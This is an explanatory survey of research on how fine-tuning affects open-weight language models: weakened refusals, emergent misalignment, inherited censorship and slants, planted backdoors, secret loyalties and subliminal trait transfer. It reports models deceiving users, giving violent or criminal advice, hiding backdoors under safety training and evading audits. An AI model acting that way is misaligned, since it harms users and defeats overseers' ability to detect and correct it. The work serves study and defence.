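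Ji and colleagues saved three successive stages of a model during fine-tuning and trained each stage on the outputs of another. Moving back to an earlier stage was easier than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny (a training loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721). In a second experiment, they trained models on varying amounts of safe conversation and then on some unsafe conversation. Models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Larger models and models with more original training also lost their safety faster.

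If elasticity is real and grows with size, it would be bad for owners of large models. But these experiments used data that directly opposed the safety training, which an honest owner would not do. The theorem also assumes that a model fits all its data at once, although fine-tuning comes last, and it assumes a statistical distribution for the data.

Newer results only partly fit the elasticity explanation. It doesn't obviously explain why maths problems do so much less harm than everyday instructions. Guo and colleagues also gave two versions of Llama extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000, and neither version gave harmful answers at first. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the first gave harmful answers 85.7 per cent of the time and the second 59.6 per cent. Safety fell less in the version with more safety training, whereas rebound would suggest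 that it should fall more.

### Overlapping directions in the weights

Training a model on harmless examples changes its billions of weights, and those changes can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if none of the examples are about safety.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed Qwen3-8B through such a journey as it trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly. They first found a "danger" direction V, the direction in which harmful training moves the weights. At each step t they then calculated the projection

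p(t) = ⟨θ_t − θ_0, V/‖V‖⟩,

which is how far the weights θ had moved along V since the start. The projection rose steadily. At first safety declined only a little, from about 5 to 4 on the paper's scale, while the projection climbed from 0 to 6. After that the weights moved more slowly, but the safety score collapsed to below 1. If this pattern is common, an owner who tests a model halfway through training may get false reassurance.

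It is less clear that the direction is specific to danger. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found strong overlap between the main directions of helpful and harmful updates, and concluded that these are general directions of learning, with no separate part of the weights reserved for safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues found similar evidence. In one type of weight matrix, the update from harmless training was slightly more similar to the update from one harmful data set (cosine similarity 0.29) than the updates from two harmful data sets were to each other (0.26).

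The overlap in the Qwen3 experiment may also have a simpler explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning both to find the danger direction and to train on Dolly, but they used preference training to find the contrasting "safety" direction. Some of the movement towards danger rather than safety may just reflect this difference in method. Safety did fall when they deliberately pushed the weights along the danger direction, so moving that way is harmful, whatever else the direction represents.

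A related explanation is that the damage comes from a minority of examples whose updates conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. Training on them still raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 52.7 per cent with one selection method and 66.7 per cent with another, compared with 76.2 per cent for 100 random examples. An owner could reduce the damage by selecting data this way but could not prevent it.

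### Safety routing

When a model stops refusing harmful requests, it may have lost the ability to tell them from harmless ones, or it may still recognise them and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues tested which was happening with probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally. They trained the probes to recognise harmful requests in the original chat models, then applied them unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions.

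At the last word of the request, the frozen probes worked as well as before. In every version, they ranked a harmful request above a harmless one in at least 99.87 per cent of pairs, even in a model that answered 91.7 per cent of the harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. There, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 per cent for the others. The more harmful requests a version answered, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87).

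So these models still register harm, but that information has less influence on how the answer starts. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and call the link between recognising a request and refusing it "safety routing". They measured how sensitive each block of weights was, using the largest eigenvalue of the matrix

F = (1/N) Σ g_i g_iᵀ,

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct output on example i. A large eigenvalue means that a small change in the weights can alter that probability a lot. After 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in one block of the final layer had risen 11.2 times. For answers to science questions the rise was only 1.2 times.

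Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of the damaged model's preference for refusing. This shows little, because almost no computation remains after the final layer, so copying its state is nearly the same as copying the output. How easily refusal returns is better evidence. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero. Ten examples could hardly teach a model what harm is, so it must have kept most of that knowledge.

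Of the explanations so far, routing fits the most evidence, and it is compatible with the finding about first words because the routing acts where the answer begins. But Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change they measured causes the loss of refusal. The probes were also weaker on requests from unfamiliar collections, where even the reading at the request kept only 84 per cent of its original separation in the weakened versions. Neither team can yet explain why only some harmless data sets disturb the routing.

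### Learning to stop refusing

*Safety Offset Learning* offers a partial explanation of why ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. If an owner trains the model to answer these requests, it may learn to refuse less in general, even when a request is harmful.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that this happened only when the original model often refused the harmless requests and those requests shared no obvious surface feature that the model could learn to ignore. In one comparison, the original Llama refused two sets of harmless requests about equally often (94 and 91 per cent). The model complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests after training on the set that had such a feature, and with 69 per cent after training on the set that had none.

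The team built these data sets to produce the effect, so the figures are little evidence of how often owners cause it by accident. But a well-meaning owner could easily build a similar data set. Suppose the developer trained the appliance shop's assistant to refuse advice on electrical repairs, and the proprietor collects hundreds of those refused questions and supplies sensible answers. All the answers are harmless, and the questions vary enough that no single feature distinguishes them. Perplexity did something similar when it trained DeepSeek R1 to discuss censored subjects, and a compressed version of the resulting model also lost some unrelated refusals. One case can't show that safety offset was the cause, but the theory predicts this kind of side effect.

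Safety offset may also explain why the ordinary Alpaca examples weakened safety so little in this team's experiments, since a model that already answers nearly all of its training requests has few refusals to unlearn. It does not explain the larger losses from Alpaca in the other two studies, so it is probably one cause among several.

### What owners publish

The experiments so far used data and settings that researchers chose. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and posted on Hugging Face. They scored each model on harmful requests, computer misuse, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and general ability, and compared its scores with those of the original developer's released assistant. The table shows the average change in points on a 100-point scale. Higher scores are better in every column, so a fall in over-refusal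 means that the models refused more harmless requests.

| Original model | Versions | Harmful requests | Computer misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The most consistent loss was in general ability. Safety changed much less than in the laboratory experiments, and in two of the four model families the average score on harmful requests improved slightly. One Qwen version made for calling software tools gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on over-refusal, so it had apparently become less willing to answer requests in general.

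Even the modest losses for the smallest Llama come partly from counting Meta's base model as one of the eight versions, though it never had the assistant training that the others started from. Excluding the base model reduces the average loss from 4.9 to 3.1 points on harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 on computer misuse.

These averages are not estimates for Hugging Face as a whole. For the small models, Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four originals, filtered them by keyword and by how well their makers had documented them, and then picked a varied set by hand. The set included some models that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. Carelessly documented models, which may well be the carelessly trained ones, were unlikely to be selected, and an assistant that a shop never published could not be selected at all.

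The scoring is also noisy. Three AI judges voted on each answer and all agreed only 22.4 per cent of the time, and Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the changes only as indications. A Llama version whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals lost just 1.9 points on harmful requests. The small drop may reflect the test, or the original model's low score of 55.8, more than the effect of removing refusals.

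The survey shows that laboratory results like a jump from 6 to 75 per cent are not typical of published fine-tunes. It also shows that a model's description can't replace a test, because some models whose makers had included safety notes changed very little and others had large safety losses.

### Whether less refusal means worse alignment

A defender of decentralisation can object that all this is about refusal, and that an owner may want a model that refuses less. A locksmith school needs an assistant that explains how to open locks, and a poisons unit needs one that discusses lethal doses. If a developer's caution gets in the way of legitimate work, removing some of it makes the AI better aligned with both its owner and its users.

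Qi and colleagues took the categories for their 2023 test from two companies' usage policies, so the test partly measured obedience to the developer. Political campaigning was one of the categories most affected, and a campaign office might reasonably consider that change an improvement. The probe results also suggest that the fine-tuned models have not become confused about harm, and they don't indicate that the models have acquired harmful aims of their own. The models mostly do more of what the person typing asks.

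But the objection only covers owners who chose the change. The appliance shop only wanted a friendlier assistant. If the assistant will now also help a stranger plan a robbery, the shop doesn't know that its model has changed in a way it didn't intend. Weakening the safety training may also bring no benefit. The Llama model that Wang, Hu and colleagues had trained to stop refusing still refused 3.5 per cent of ordinary harmless instructions, against 3.0 per cent before. Even where the owner and the user are both content, the people in the bank being robbed have not agreed to the change. A locksmiths' school could reasonably accept fewer refusals about locks after comparing test results from before and after fine-tuning. An owner whose model is damaged by accident doesn't get that choice, and the damage isn't limited to one subject.

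The objection is right that refusal is a narrow measure. None of these fine-tuning experiments tested whether a model had become less honest or had changed its goals. The shop's assistant could pass every refusal test in this literature and still have learned from the sales transcripts to invent defects in customers' washing machines. Cao and colleagues counted harmful answers. Guo and colleagues added tests of knowledge, and Han and Takahashi added over-refusal and general ability. Ji and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but only as training data, and they recorded how easily a model learned it, not whether its answers were true. Evidence about honesty has to come from other work, such as the experiment in which a model trained on users' approval learned to lie about ticket bookings, or research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow,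 flawed examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

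## When narrow training changes a model's whole character

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example gives harmful advice and voices hostile views to people who asked about something else. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. For an owner, this is worse than losing some refusals, because a model that has stopped refusing does harm only when somebody asks for it, while emergent misalignment can leave the model misaligned with everyone, including the owner.

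### Code with hidden flaws

Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists answers in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity.

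Another AI scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original rates were 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. The 6 per cent rate is therefore the better guide, and it means that even this model answered normally most of the time.

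Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the original study's two control conditions in *Conditional misalignment*. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same flawed code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same code. The difference lay in what the code implied about its author. Giving flawed code to someone who needs working code is a betrayal, while giving it to a teacher who requested it is helpful.

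Later results cast some doubt on the second control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they worded the questions as if the user were preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o was barely affected. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, training on the teaching version led to slightly more misaligned answers than training on the original (4.5 to 8.0 per cent, against 1.8 to 5.2). Implied intent evidently matters a lot in some models, but an owner can't rely on a legitimate reason in the prompt to make bad examples harmless.

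### Bad advice about cars, money and medicine

The effect doesn't require code or a very large model. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team saw it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and that one model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while 99 per cent of its answers stayed coherent. Turner's team also produced the effect by training a single rank-1 adapter, which in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns means adjusting only 8,192 numbers.

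Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had an AI write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong ones. In every field, the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice. When a user who needed money quickly asked it for ideas, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

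Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, and an owner who read the data quickly would miss the subtle errors. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not simply a loss of refusals. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini, which was given no bad examples to copy, only higher scores for wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes began to refer to a "bad boy persona".

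### What kind of author would write this?

In the leading explanation, a model learns how doctors, swindlers and film villains tend to write because its original training requires it to predict their text. These patterns are called personas, and assistant training makes one helpful persona dominant. According to the persona selection model, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) explains it, training an assistant to insert flaws into code is evidence that the assistant is malicious or sarcastic, so those traits grow stronger and affect its answers on other subjects.

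A toy calculation shows how the original controls fit this explanation. Suppose the odds that the assistant is a saboteur rather than an honest programmer start at one to a million. A saboteur adds an undisclosed flaw half the time and an honest programmer 5 per cent of the time, so each flawed example multiplies the odds by 10. After six examples the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to one. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it about equally often, so the odds would hardly change. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, and the experiments used thousands of examples.

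The calculation also leaves out a third character, the incompetent programmer, who writes flawed code without meaning harm and has no particular wish to rob banks. The persona account is incomplete without a reason why training favours the malicious character over the incompetent one. The reason may be that the examples are otherwise skilful, which makes honest error a less likely explanation for the flaws.

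Researchers have found patterns inside models that support this account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each a direction in that activity. Of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the strongest feature to ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran similar experiments on four open-weight models, where strengthening a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some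 features linked to helpful personas weakened during the training that caused misalignment, and that reactivating them could realign the model.

Nadaf then tested whether the structure exists before the bad training begins. Nadaf had an ordinary Qwen model read identical responses under two system prompts, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in internal activity gave a small set of persona directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to 45.4 per cent. This is strong evidence that the directions can produce misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through them, because blocking them also stopped the model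 from learning the narrow bad behaviour being taught.

### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They see ordinary generalisation, in which training affects a new question more if the model already represents it as similar to the training data. They took 822 real user prompts and measured how far each lay from the centre of the bad data inside the original model. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the closer prompts drew more "evil" answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. (The figure overstates how predictable a single answer is, since it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer of each model.)

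Other results are harder to explain with a single evil character. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model worse.

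A defender of the persona account can reply that a model may learn a character that appears only in certain settings. Dubiński and colleagues found something like this when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the persona account less predictive. The persona and similarity accounts could both be right, but if the character appears only in settings similar to the training data, similarity explains when the harm occurs and the persona explains only what form it takes.

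*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning also makes a model's personas less distinct. When models fine-tuned on harmful data answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers across repeats of the same role.

Schreiber and Goldstein blame misalignment on training that continues for too long. They saved copies of each model during training on insecure code. On average, the last copy without significant misalignment had already learned 93 per cent of the task. But with reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared when only 38.6 per cent of the task was learned, and stopping early never avoided it without giving up more than a tenth of the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tune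 and found no strong run that was better aligned for the same training loss. Overtraining therefore looks like a cause in some cases but can't be the whole explanation.

### How much it varies

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, with two runs for each model. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. When one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, it wrote about confronting them with a gun. A copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models. Honesty suffered more often than the main test suggested. Models stated significantly more misconceptions in 13 of the insecure-code runs, but only seven runs showed broad misalignment.

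Domingues and colleagues compared eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad examples and found no clear relationship with size. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

where r is how often the original model showed the behaviour and r′ how often the fine-tuned one did. A rise from 40 to 70 per cent gives a Δ of 0.5. The table shows averages for five of the models.

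| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Ministral's result may partly reflect lost ability. The Llama and Gemma results are more troubling for an owner, because these models became more deceptive while remaining about as capable as before. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may come from its unusual design, since the low-rank matrices were applied to attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and data had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

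Low misalignment rates need careful interpretation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, graded the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the AI judge and on how they treated borderline scores. They also trained a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. It gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5 per cent after training on toilet humour. A rate of 5 per cent therefore doesn't show that a model has inferred malice from its training data.

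### Reversing it

After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 per cent, so the repair data can be about a different subject. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

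Other experiments cast doubt on whether so little data really repairs a model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, after which it looked normal on the usual questions. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the original training data, 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, which is a low rate, but the model had never behaved this way before the bad training.

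Diluting the bad data hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned under the Python prompt. The same team tested inoculation prompting, a method Anthropic has used in its own training, in which the training prompts present the bad behaviour as expected. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under a prompt calling them malicious and evil mostly behaved well when later used without a prompt. But some harmless-looking prompts brought the misalignment back. It was especially common under one that closely resembled the lines about political correctness behind Grok's worst failure.

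### What a careless owner would notice

If the appliance shop's salespeople invented defects, its sales transcripts, like the insecure code, show someone secretly harming people who asked for honest help. A model trained on those transcripts might learn only to invent defects, or it might also start giving bad advice about money or health to customers who mention such things in passing. The shop's sales figures would look fine in either case.

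The likelihood of broad misalignment depends on how much of the training data is bad and who wrote it. Wang and colleagues saw it when 25 per cent of health answers were subtly wrong, but only at 75 per cent for code. Most of the strongest results also come from answers that an AI was told to get wrong. When Wang and colleagues used natural human writing, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. Vetter and colleagues likewise conclude that the structure of the responses or phrasing typical of AI plays an important part, and that relevant content alone is not enough. A shop that trains a model on real transcripts, a few of them dishonest, is probably at less risk than the headline experiments suggest. But misalignment can also arise without any bad advice in the data. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues,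 in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced emergent misalignment by removing a model's refusals in one narrow field, which is roughly what a locksmiths' school or a computer-security firm might want to do.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* warns that inspecting the data may not reveal the problem, so an owner has to test the model. The simplest test is to put the same open-ended questions to the original and the fine-tuned model and have another AI grade the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein took three answers to each of 240 prompts, or 720 per model. If 1 per cent of a model's answers are misaligned, a test of that size has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of missing them all, compared with 45 per cent for a test with 80 answers. If an answer and its grading use 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost five dollars, testing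 both models with 720 answers each costs about seven dollars.

General questions can still miss the damage. On the eight original questions, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on wrong maths scored zero on average, though their deception had risen by 0.31 on the Δ scale. The team's own benchmark has 3,202 items. Running it with ten answers per item and one judge would cost roughly 160 dollars per model at the same assumed price. The owner should also ask questions in the style of the training data, which for the shop means asking about money or health in the middle of a conversation about washing machines. Looking for persona features inside the model could give an earlier warning, since the main one became more active in GPT-4o when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. But this requires a sparse autoencoder for that model and someone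 who knows how to use it, so most shops couldn't do it.

Almost any owner can therefore afford the basic tests, and the greater obstacle is knowing that they are needed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that anyone who fine-tunes a model should publish new safety evaluations, because the original ones apply only to the version the developer released. We have little evidence on how many small owners do any such testing, and we can't estimate it from the models Han and Takahashi examined, because those were hand-picked. Even Perplexity, which has far more money and expertise than a shop, included no dangerous requests in its published tests of R1 1776.

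A company that hosts fine-tuning could routinely run these tests on every customised model. The shop might not discover a problem until a customer choosing a washing machine asks about money.

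## What owners inherit without knowing it

An owner who downloads a model inherits the developer's choices of data, examples and scores, and some of those choices produce political slants. Somebody could also have planted behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning can't reveal a fault in the original, because both versions have it. Owners can also introduce traits by training on text that another model wrote.

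### Slants from the developer

DeepSeek R1's censorship is in its weights, so it persists when someone runs the model privately. An owner who only counts refusals would miss most of it. *R1dacted* collected prompts that R1 censors. R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of them and gave the rest a stock answer favourable to China, without its usual written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's hosted R1 and got an error or an empty reply for only 12, but found substantial censorship in the wording and content of the other answers.

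A model's slant can survive when another company builds on the model. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese models and models that others had built on them, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. Abeja, a Japanese company, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model once replied that Alibaba had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian assistant built on DeepSeek's V3, gave a balanced answer about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the testers misspelt "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. The testers asked most questions only three times, so the study doesn't show how often such answers occur.

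A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question and the country it concerns. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models, including open-weight ones, refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place.

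American models have political slants too. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of pairs of models. Their tool learns one dictionary of features for both models but reserves part of it for features that only one model has. With no features specified in advance, it found one for alignment with the Communist Party in Qwen3 8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the American feature made Llama assert American superiority, while adjusting the Chinese one switched Qwen's censorship on or off. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models leaned left before the researchers gave them any political training.

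A developer need not intend any of this. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. In nearly 80 per cent of cases, the retrained model's answer was friendlier to Beijing than the original's. A public collection of web text that developers use for training contains similar material. Osmonbekov also describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board, in which ten commercial models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14 per cent in freer ones. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick produced every protest flyer requested against Donald Trump but none of the five requested against Xi Jinping.

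The appliance shop's customers will rarely ask about either man, but a bank has more reason to worry about inherited censorship. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that financial firms have hesitated to build on Chinese models partly because this censorship could skew their results, such as an assessment of China's property market. An owner who knows about a slant can try to train it out, as Perplexity did with R1 1776, but Colville and colleagues think most developers lack the time, money and knowledge of China to do so thoroughly.

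### Behaviour planted to stay hidden

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training. When the researchers tried to remove it by training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour, the models could learn to hide it better. An owner therefore can't assume that further training for another purpose will remove a backdoor.

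General testing is also unlikely to find a hidden behaviour. If a trigger occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a test with 720 ordinary questions has about a 0.7 per cent chance of including it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a planted behaviour wrote freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to that behaviour. Comparing the model's internal activity with another model's made that text stand out.

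A secret loyalty makes a model covertly favour a particular person or organisation, one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues described in their work on coups. It is harder to find than a simple backdoor because it can appear in many ways. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave three sizes of Qwen a loyalty to one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations not meant to do so. On everyday prompts, the models behaved almost exactly as before.

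Lamerton and Roger then tested the models with five standard sets of questions, looking only at the models' replies. The tests detected nothing when the auditor knew that a secret loyalty might exist, or even when the auditor knew what circumstances would activate it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate rose, but never above 17 per cent. Checking the training data worked much better. An AI reading samples of the data could pick out the planted examples even when they were a small share of it, though less precisely as the share fell. Owners can run this check on data they add themselves, but most open-weight developers don't publish the data used to train the original model.

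Access to the weights allows other methods, which have done well on backdoors that researchers planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It was less reliable when the planted behaviour could vary. The review also describes simple probes of internal activity that detected, almost without error, when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested by examining the weights without running the model. But the models were very small, and the method did worse when the backdoor's maker had trained the model to evade it.

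The Microsoft result also doesn't rule out a high false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have more than a 5 per cent chance of passing 13 clean models in a row. If backdoors are rare, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate could mean that most alarms are false. For example, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner caught 88 per cent of those, only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real. An owner would need to examine the flagged models more carefully to tell which ones had backdoors.

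### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student to name its favourite animal, it often chooses the cat.

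The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same original model. A toy example shows why. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its output on number questions is u + v, and its fondness for cats is u. Someone makes a teacher by raising u to 1, which also raises the output on number questions to 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 trains only to match that output. Because both weights affect the output equally, training raises each to 0.5, and the student becomes half as fond of cats as its teacher. In a student built from a different original model, the output on number questions might depend on v and a third weight, w. Training would then raise those two and leave u at 0.

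Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result about a single small training step. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), let the student start from weights θ₀ and let the teacher have weights θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is small. If training moves the student by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε δ·Δ.

A small enough step therefore brings the student closer whenever δ·Δ is positive. Let J be the matrix showing how each output on the training questions responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference with a step of size η, it moves by δ = ηεJᵀJΔ, so

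δ·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖².

This can't be negative, whatever the questions are about. The argument only works if the two models share an origin, because J has to describe both. It covers one small step and doesn't show how strongly any particular trait will transfer over a whole training run.

The strength of the effect varies widely. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen it depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was a fragile by-product of low-rank fine-tuning.

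*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. A student trained on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat 3 per cent of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87 per cent when it was trained with matrices of rank 1. But penalties that kept the weights small also strengthened the effect, as did more data, and with enough data it appeared even when all the weights were trained. Feng and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from any constraint that favours simple solutions. Low-rank training is the method small owners can afford. It often does less damage to safety training than changing all the weights, but it may make hidden traits easier to pass on.

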